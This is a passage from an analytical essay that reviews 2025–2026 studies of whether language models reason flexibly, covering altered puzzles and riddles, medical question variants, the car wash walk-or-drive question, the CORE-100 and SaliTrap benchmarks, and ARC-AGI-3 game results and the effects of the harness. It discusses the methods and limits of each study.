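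In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem. Survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the game with boxes instead of doors. The contestant picks box A, and the host shows that box C holds a goat. Should the contestant change? A survivor might well prefer the goat, because it provides milk and meat, whereas a car is little use without petrol.

All 20 models advised switching to box B, and none mentioned that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none treated it as relevant to the choice. Claude came closest to the point by referring to "limited resources", but concluded that the maths was the same.

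Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and discarded four. The ten remaining respondents all considered that the contestant might prefer a goat. Six favoured staying with box A, three said or implied that the choice depended on which prize the contestant wanted, and one wanted the goat already on show in box C. Two of those six wrongly thought the odds were now even. The models, by contrast, got the probabilities right but missed the change in the prizes.

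The gap remains large even if all four discarded replies count against the people. In that case, 10 of 14 people raised the point, and none of the 20 models did. But the models were less varied than they might seem, because six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

Discarding four replies weakens the claim that everyone saw the point. Two gave an answer without a reason, and Collins and Thorne concede that they may not have made clear that they wanted one. The other two were still disputing the standard solution. Only people who gave reasons could mention the value of a goat, so removing those who gave none was bound to raise the proportion who mentioned it.

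A more serious problem is that the people had a hint. They heard the original puzzle and its answer immediately before being asked the version with an apocalypse, so they could guess that the apocalypse mattered. The models received the question without this introduction. One person ended a reply with "It's about context, innit?", which suggests that at least some of them had guessed the purpose of the test. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same introduction, or give it to neither. It would also include a version with an irrelevant change, such as playing the game on a Tuesday, to test whether people look for significance in any change.

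It is also doubtful that "switch" is wrong. Let *c* be the value of the car to the contestant and *g* the value of a goat. Staying is worth *c*/3 + 2*g*/3 on average, and switching is worth 2*c*/3 + *g*/3. Switching is therefore better by (*c* − *g*)/3, so the contestant should switch if the car is worth more to them and stay if the goat is. Collins and Thorne did not say which the survivors preferred, but they did say that the survivors had agreed to play the Monty Hall game, in which the car is traditionally the prize. The models can fairly lose marks for not mentioning that the choice depends on the contestant's preference, but their advice would be right for a survivor who wanted the car. The better-known question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash has a clearer answer.

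Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, removed the ambiguity by stating the contestant's goal. In their version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. The contestant wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal to have it back. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one.

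The contestant should stay, for the following reasons:

1. The contestant's door hides the valuable sheep with probability 1/3. The host then has only the ordinary sheep to show, so this case keeps its full weight of 1/3.
2. The contestant's door hides the car with probability 1/3. The host then chooses between two sheep and shows the ordinary one half the time, which gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
3. The contestant's door cannot hide the ordinary sheep, because the host has just shown it behind another door.
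4. The valuable sheep is therefore behind the contestant's own door with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

Several of the 2026 models that Avena and colleagues tested still advised switching, which is the classical answer. This is better evidence for Prediction 2 than the apocalypse question, because here the classical answer is definitely wrong.

### Overshadowing

Collins and Thorne take their two examples of overshadowing, the failure that Prediction 2 describes, from the writer Nikhil Anand, who tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, a cat's survival depends on a random nuclear event. Anand changed it so that the cat was already dead when it was put into the box. When he asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later, GPT-4o answered 50%.

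Anand's other example came from the puzzle of a farmer who must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. Anand left out the wolf and the cabbage, so the farmer only had to take the goat across. GPT-4o still proposed a series of crossings.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such mistakes. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer only requires counting the days. They put each version to nine models ten times, without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

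The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly, but 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models supplied a trick where none was needed. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones.

A model might treat a question as a trick question because it resembles a riddle, even if the model has never seen that riddle. To test for memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Prediction 2 implies this pattern, which is hard to explain if altered riddles are just harder in general.

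The comparison with people is less reliable. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, which makes sense for measuring how well people solve riddles, but it also removed the people most likely to make the models' mistake. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might well bring up the horse before noticing that the day has changed.

Avena and colleagues took the opposite approach to the same question, keeping the logic of classic probability puzzles but changing the story, so that the old answer was still correct but harder to recognise. Average scores fell by more than 20%. This drop may understate how much models gain from recognising a puzzle, because some of the stronger models identified the original despite the new story.

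### Altered medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in medical examinations. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they took multiple-choice questions from a standard test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer to 68 of the questions. All six models tested did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 93% to 84% correct, and Llama 3.3 fell from 81% to 43%.

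Overshadowing does not explain all of those drops. The patient and the illness stayed the same while the answer options changed. A test-taker has to rule out every alternative to choose "None of the other answers", which is harder than recognising a correct diagnosis on a list. Doctors might also have scored lower, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) changed the medical facts instead in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions, many of which pair a familiar warning sign with a fact that makes the usual conclusion impossible. One patient takes blood thinners, which normally raises the suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but has no brain. Another question is about how to recheck the blood pressure of a patient with an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 suggested a special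 forehead cuff, which does not exist.

The best model in that study scored 52%, and five physicians averaged 66%. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 consistently answered nine of those 20 correctly. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people keep using a familiar method after it has stopped being the best one (the Einstellung effect), so doctors may be prone to overshadowing too, though not necessarily on the same questions as models.

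Members of the same group later gave these questions to newer reasoning models. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, 2026) reports that strong reasoning models performed as well as physicians. On the questions that physicians most often missed, the five best models scored between 55% and 70%. But a preprint of the original study had been public since February 2025, almost a year before the retest, and the group had put its questions online. The newer models may have reasoned better, or their training data may have included the questions.

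*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the symptoms that distinguish one disease from another, so the correct diagnosis changes. The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the original patient correctly gave the altered patient the same diagnosis. The paper reports that leading models diagnosed the original patients well but often made this error with the altered ones. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptom completely.

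The two sets of questions differ too much to show that models pass published questions and fail new ones. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and most of the unchanged symptoms still fitted the original diagnosis. A model that kept the original diagnosis may have weighed the evidence badly without being misled by a well-known case. Faulty questions probably do not explain the result, since four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and 96.1% met their standards.

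### Why later models pass

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse question differently within "a year or two" if their paper was published and discussed, or sooner if developers added the answer by hand. *Synthese* published the paper on 2 April 2026, so the forecast could still come true. There appears to be no published rerun of the question on 2026 models. The nearest substitute is the sheep version, which several of those models failed.

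Even a pass would not settle much. Suppose a model in 2027 answers that it depends on whether the contestant would rather have a goat. Collins and Thorne would say it had learned this from discussion of their paper. Someone who thinks models reason better each year would say it had worked the answer out. Both sides expect this answer, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other. The same is true of the glass doors and the retested medical questions.

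In their abstract, Collins and Thorne deny that ChatGPT's success with the glass doors came from an improved ability to reason. In the paper itself, they accept that larger models and better training can improve performance, and argue only that new writing or developers' corrections can explain sudden gains on particular kinds of question. This more careful claim is easier to defend, because now that models have proved open conjectures in mathematics, it would be hard to maintain that their reasoning has not improved at all.

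Some evidence suggests that new writing is not the whole explanation, even for puzzles. Avena and colleagues tested eight models with and without extended reasoning on 20 counterintuitive probability problems. Nearly all did better with extended reasoning, with the notable exception of Mistral Large 3. Extended reasoning does not give a model new discussions of a puzzle to read, so the gain must have come from how the model used what it had already learned.

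Extended reasoning did not help with the apocalypse version of the puzzle, however. Collins and Thorne's panel included two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and both advised switching, like the rest. More calculation helps a model that has set the problem up correctly, but it does not help if the setup leaves out whether the contestant wants the car.

To separate the two explanations, a tester would need questions that stay unpublished while models change. The tester could write many altered puzzles, each with a stated goal and one right answer, and divide them at random into two groups. The tester would publish one group online, where people could discuss it, keep the other private, and give both to successive generations of models.

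If P₁ and P₂ are the scores of an older and a newer model on the published puzzles, and S₁ and S₂ are their scores on the private ones, the effect of publication is:

(P₂ − P₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

Suppose scores on the published puzzles rose from 20% to 90%, while scores on the private ones rose from 20% to 30%. Publication would then account for 60 points of the 70-point gain, and Collins and Thorne would be largely right. If scores on both groups rose to 90%, publication would account for none of the gain.

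The private group would need two kinds of control. Some puzzles should contain a change that makes no difference, so that a model could not succeed by assuming that every change matters. Others should use the same logic in an unfamiliar story, to show whether familiarity with the famous original causes the errors. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses the second kind of control in puzzles about what people can work out from one another's knowledge. It places the same logic both in classic stories and in new ones that the researchers could not find in print or online.

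The private puzzles would be hard to keep secret, because testing most leading models means sending the questions to a company's computers. Testers could use new private puzzles for each generation of models, or test models that they can download and run themselves. A harder problem is that models might learn a general lesson from discussions of the published puzzles and apply it to the private ones, as the discussion of glass doors may have helped with the goats. To limit this, testers should keep whole types of alteration private. If models improved on those types too, Collins and Thorne could still say that the lesson came from human writing, but people also learn general lessons from what others write, and we usually call the result better reasoning.

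The riddle experiment is a limited version of such a test, because Fascendini and colleagues gave the same altered riddles to two generations of Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops between the real and altered riddles, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest of all nine models. Discussion of the alterations in the training data is unlikely to explain the difference, since the researchers made them for the experiment. But Claude Opus 4.6, another recent model, also had one of the largest drops, so the improvement in Google's models did not extend to every recent model.

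## The car wash question

Prediction 3 is that models miss unstated conditions. Unlike an altered riddle, which includes the detail that changes its answer, the questions that test this prediction leave out the decisive fact because everyone takes it for granted. Researchers were testing machines for this kind of common sense well before chatbots existed, and the history of their best-known test explains why newer tests come in pairs.

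### Winograd schemas

In his 1972 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd discussed the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. Neither version explains why fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, so readers have to supply that themselves.

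In 2010 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed pairs like this as a test of understanding and named them Winograd schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped build the test, recount what became of it in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Both sentences in a pair must sound natural, and common word pairings must not reveal the answer. A sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. Any clue other than the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so a program that relies on such clues does no better than guessing, while people score about 95%.

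The best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar problems at the only competition, held in 2016. Language models did much better within a few years. On a standard set of 273 sentences, the best score rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November.

Kocijan and colleagues do not think these models had acquired common sense. Other researchers had found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The association points to the roof, because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Scores also fell significantly when researchers tightened the scoring and changed the training data and the task format.

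The designers gave up on their test after a machine had passed it, but doubts about the test were older. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis as early as February 2011 that engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Several others said much the same before any program did well.

### Walk or drive

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that the car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

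Four days after the post, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He made each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Over ten tries, five models were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never. Models that chose to walk usually explained that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

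Opper also had another company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% of them said drive, a much lower figure than Wunderlich had expected. Only seven of the models did better over ten tries. The people had two buttons and no reason to think for long, so haste may explain many of the wrong answers. Even so, living around cars did not make the answer obvious to everyone.

Some right answers had little to do with needing the car at the car wash. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten further runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and rather old model, was right all ten times, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. One question is not enough to tell whether the smaller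 model's answers reflected the need to have the car there or just a tendency to recommend driving.

Prediction 1 is that models fail on questions nobody has yet discussed in writing, so the timing of Wunderlich's test matters. It came too soon for any of the models to have learned from the online discussion, yet five were reliably right. Such evidence could be gathered only briefly. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company researcher Marina Danilevsky explains that models no longer get the question wrong, because they have learned it from Reddit.

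### Distance and the unstated condition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked what determines the answer. They began with seven open models, whose weights anyone can download. With such a model, researchers can read off the probability of each answer directly. The experiment went as follows:

1. They asked each model about a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The right answer is always to drive.
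2. They asked about a coffee shop at the same distances. Here it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.
3. For each question they calculated *s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive). A positive score favours walking, and a negative one favours driving.
4. They compared the two sets of scores. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance, and distance would make no difference to it. If that need were only one consideration among others, the score would fall with distance just as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point.

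All seven models showed the second pattern. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. The difference of 3.5 means wanting to wash the car divided the odds of walking by about 33 (e^3.5). But the odds started so high that they still favoured walking by more than 130 to 1. Averaged over all distances, the reduction was between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. Six of the seven favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Beyond that point their answer was right, but mainly because the walk had become too long.

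The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it responded to the car wash condition in the same way as the other models. It had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so an average reduction of 2.5 was enough to make it favour driving.

However, a falling score does not prove poor understanding. Someone who knows that the car must come along might still feel surer about driving when the car wash is ten kilometres away. But GPT-OSS-120B also chose to drive in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs and did badly on the broader set of questions described below, which makes the case against it more convincing. Another limitation is that the researchers measure the probability of the answer before the model has written anything, so the method shows only a first inclination, which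 a few sentences of reasoning might overturn.

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and gave them to 14 models. In 142 of these prompts an unstated condition ruled out the tempting answer. The conditions were of five kinds:

| Unstated condition | Example of the mistake | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Something has to be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
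| The method has to be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The business has to offer the service | Going to a petrol station for a tyre repair | 83.9% |
| The timing or the order of steps has to be right | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7% |

Models did worst when something had to be at the destination, possibly because in most writing about whether to walk or drive, the car is the means of transport and not the thing that needs transporting. The researchers also wrote three versions of 19 scenarios, such as one with a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as walking became less appealing.

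### Selectivity

"Drive" is the right answer for a customer with a dirty car but bad advice for someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. If a model recommends driving in both cases, its first answer is correct but doesn't depend on where the car needs to be. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a small edit removes the unstated condition and reverses the right answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" means a person can carry the object without a vehicle.

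Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in both. In July 2026 they gave the pairs to ten models, asking each question seven times. They then calculated selectivity, which is how far a model's choice changes when the condition is removed:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Here *p*A is how often the model chooses the action the condition requires, such as driving, when the condition applies. *p*R is how often it chooses that action after the edit removes the condition. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking scores 0 − 0 = 0. GPT-5.4 chose the action in 92% of its answers when the condition applied and in 31% when it did not, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

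| | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
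| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher than the human raters, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The margins for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the human score. If anything, the comparison favours the people, because the researchers used the same ratings to discard scenarios on which people disagreed.

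Every model acted on absent conditions more often than it missed real ones, which is the opposite of the error that Prediction 3 describes. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually acted on one that the edit had removed. It would have ranked first on a test made up only of questions like the original car wash one, but it ranked fourth on selectivity.

The cause is unclear. Models may have learned from the viral question and others like it that the answer usually depends on an overlooked requirement, which would be a form of overshadowing. But the car wash question alone cannot explain the error, which was about as common for all five kinds of condition, at 19% to 28%.

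The original error persisted, but now mostly in one kind of condition. When something had to be at the destination, the ten models together chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for each of the other kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right in these cases, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

Prediction 3 fails if a model's choice changes when the tester removes the condition but stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. Li and colleagues checked the second part by adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the couch's cover, which lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. The best models therefore passed both parts of the test in more than 80 of the 100 scenarios, which is strong evidence against any general claim that models cannot account for unstated conditions.

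The paired scenarios also showed that some apparent remedies do not work. On the 500 prompts, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share it got right on all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the pairs, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because it made the model infer conditions that were not there. Telling models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

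Models used as graders can make this mistake too. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 which condition a scenario was about, then had it grade answers to the version without that condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With a neutral grading guide, it graded all 96 correctly.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Models did much worse on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) hid each impossibility among numbers that prompt calculation. In one request, a landscaper needs to move 300 kilograms of sand with a funnel that is open at the bottom, and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a student who has just missed a university's admission score plans to start studying in two days to raise the mark on an exam already taken. A model passes if it points out the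 problem and does not go on to produce a plan.

Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the requests. Eight models passed fewer than 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed 14.4%.

These figures do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose the requests for their difficulty. Four of the 12 models in the final test took turns attempting the drafts. If a draft was too easy, another model rewrote it to hide the problem better, and only versions that had fooled a model could enter the final set. The scoring was also strict. On 44.0% of the requests, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but did the task anyway, which counted as a failure even though the user would have had some warning.

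SaliTrap also has no matching set of plans that would work, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues found that telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task is possible raised its pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. Given what similar instructions did on CORE-100, some of that gain may come from the model objecting more readily, whether or not there is a problem.

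### Knowledge that models have but do not use

To find out whether the models that failed lacked the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues asked four of them again without the task. Instead of the landscaper's calculation, for instance, a model received only a sentence describing the impossibility, and had to judge whether it was realistic and explain why. The four models gave a satisfactory answer in 90% to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and that the wording of the task had suppressed it.

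The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. It covered only requests on which the model had already recognized the problem and carried on regardless, so it was likely to recognize the problem again when asked. The researchers did not ask again about the requests on which a model had shown no sign of recognizing the problem, which made up 59.7% of the total for DeepSeek R1. The second question was also easy because the sentence already described what was impossible, so a model could do well by agreeing and adding a reason.

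A small experiment by Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, provides better evidence. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question twenty times, with the distance changed to 100 metres. The model recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. That follow-up almost gives the answer away, but two other versions of the experiment are more informative.

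In one, Jo told the model what kind of car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway at home. Even with all the facts it needed, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs. In the other, Jo left these facts out and told the model to describe the situation and the task before deciding what to do. It then recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

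A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly in all 100 runs with the same short instructions. But Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that these instructions stopped working inside the much longer instructions of a commercial interview-coaching product. There the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. The product's instructions encouraged the model to put its conclusion first, and because a model writes its answer from beginning to end, reasoning that comes later cannot change that conclusion. One reply began by recommending walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

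On Prediction 3, these experiments suggest that models miss unstated conditions because they have trouble using the relevant fact at the right moment. Ryle's defenders made a similar point about choosing between maxims. The more obvious explanation is that nobody writes these conditions down, but then supplying the facts should have solved the problem, and it mostly did not. People may rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash, but a model can work it out from what they do write about cars and washing.

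It also means the test suggested earlier for people, telling them what they may not have been told, can mislead when applied to models. On CORE-100, Llama 4 Scout chose the required action 80% of the time when the condition was unstated and 97% when a clause stated it. A similar gain in a person might suggest that the clause had supplied missing knowledge, but for a model the clause may only have been a reminder.

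This supports Dreyfus's view that finding the relevant fact is harder than storing it, but not his view that a machine would need something like a human body to find it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed only a short set of instructions that mentioned neither cars nor transport. Jo's result is also limited because the experiment included no gift-card version. When Li and colleagues gave four models a comparable instruction to break the goal into steps, only DeepSeek R1 became reliably more selective, and its score rose by only 0.04. Stating the goal first may have helped Claude with this question without making it better at judging when a condition applies.

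### Models from autumn 2026

No one appears to have published CORE-100 results for the models released since July, but there are two related tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, some with pictures. The researchers, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one older model had failed. They grouped the questions into sets of four variants and counted a set as reliably solved only if a model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

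The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they reliably solved only 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been spread evenly and at random, it would have been right on all 16 tries for about 70% of the groups (0.978^16). It was right on all 16 for 92.4% of them, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time.

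About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The model that sorted the errors classified a further 8% as cases where the respondent had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. So the error persists in the newest models, although the exam cannot show how selective they are, because its variants are meant to share the same logic rather than remove a condition.

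*EnigmaForge* (September 2026) is a closer test of whether models use what they know. A model has to work out the facts of a situation from a story and then act on a problem in it. One version of the test doesn't state the problem. To succeed, the model has to get every fact right and take the required action. When the problem was unstated, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time, as often as it did overall, so being told the problem gave it no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded only 22.0% of the time when the problem was unstated, although it ranked second among all the models at working out the facts. GPT-6 Astra ranked below it on facts, so missing information is unlikely to explain the gap. The lack of a human upbringing is also unlikely to explain it, because both models lack one.

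## Games without instructions and open mathematical problems

Collins and his opponents both expect models to succeed where the rules are fixed and a machine can check the answers (Prediction 4), so such success does little to settle their disagreement unless the tasks are also new. In 2026 models attempted two kinds of new task: computer games that nobody had written about and mathematical problems that nobody had solved. These tasks also test the strongest form of Prediction 1, that a model can only reproduce what people have already worked out and written down. Collins and Thorne come close to this view when they rate models at doctoral level in searching the literature but not in "the original thought element of the task".

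### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small, hand-designed computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 to test how well AI agents handle unfamiliar situations. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which an agent receives, at each step, a 64 by 64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and a list of available actions with names such as ACTION3. The agent has to work out which patches of colour are objects, what each action does to them, and what counts as winning. In one game, ACTION3 rotates a container and ACTION5 dips it in paint. The agent has to discover this, then work out that the aim is to reproduce a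 pattern in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before each dip.

The score depends on whether an agent finishes each level and how many actions it takes, compared with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. To score 100%, an agent must finish every level of every game without using more actions than the baseline. An agent that tried actions at random might eventually finish some levels, but it would score low on them.

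A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person achieves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 people tested the games and states that people can solve all of them, which in practice means that at least two people without special training solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

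The games' designers left out anything that depends on culture, so a player needs only basic ideas, such as the idea of an object. The games are therefore a good test of novelty, but they test Collins's central claim poorly because they don't involve collective tacit knowledge, which people learn by taking part in a group's life.

### From half a percent to nearly all

ARC Prize published some of the games and held others back. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of games, which people have not seen and so cannot discuss online. At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.51% on this set. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These games have fixed rules and a computer scores them, so for a few months they looked like a serious counterexample to Prediction 4.

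ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by the two models. Most often, a model identified what an action did but inferred no general rule from it. Within six moves, Opus identified that one action rotated the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never connected either fact to the pattern it had to copy.

The models also kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout or Pong, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. This is overshadowing, the subject of Prediction 2, in a setting with no famous question and hardly any words.

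A third kind of failure follows a misleading success. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this error. On the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, Opus kept using the same theory and never recovered.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with a different one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

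The results ARC Prize released in December followed the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the second kind of harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

### Memory or understanding?

OpenAI's researchers had found the reason for the gap in July, when they investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The model reasons privately before each action, but the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves and some brief notes. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

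The researchers changed two settings. They kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and they had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text along the way. By September, ARC Prize was testing models both ways:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
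|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's own test, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. The harness let Astra keep what it had worked out, but the settings contain no information about the games, so Astra still had to work them out itself. With much the same help, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, far less than Astra scored without it.

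It is also debatable which of the two tests is fairer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This distinction seems right. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't understand games.

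Astra's results at different levels of effort support this reading. With the standard harness, which discards its earlier reasoning, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning kept, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at maximum. This suggests that much of the extra thinking under the standard harness went into redoing earlier reasoning.

But memory does not explain everything, because the standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it keeps. A player who fully understood a game should be able to write the rules on a page and continue from there. Astra's notes evidently left out something it needed, perhaps for the same reason nobody told the early laser builders about the lead. A tester could check by giving the notes to a person who had never seen the game.

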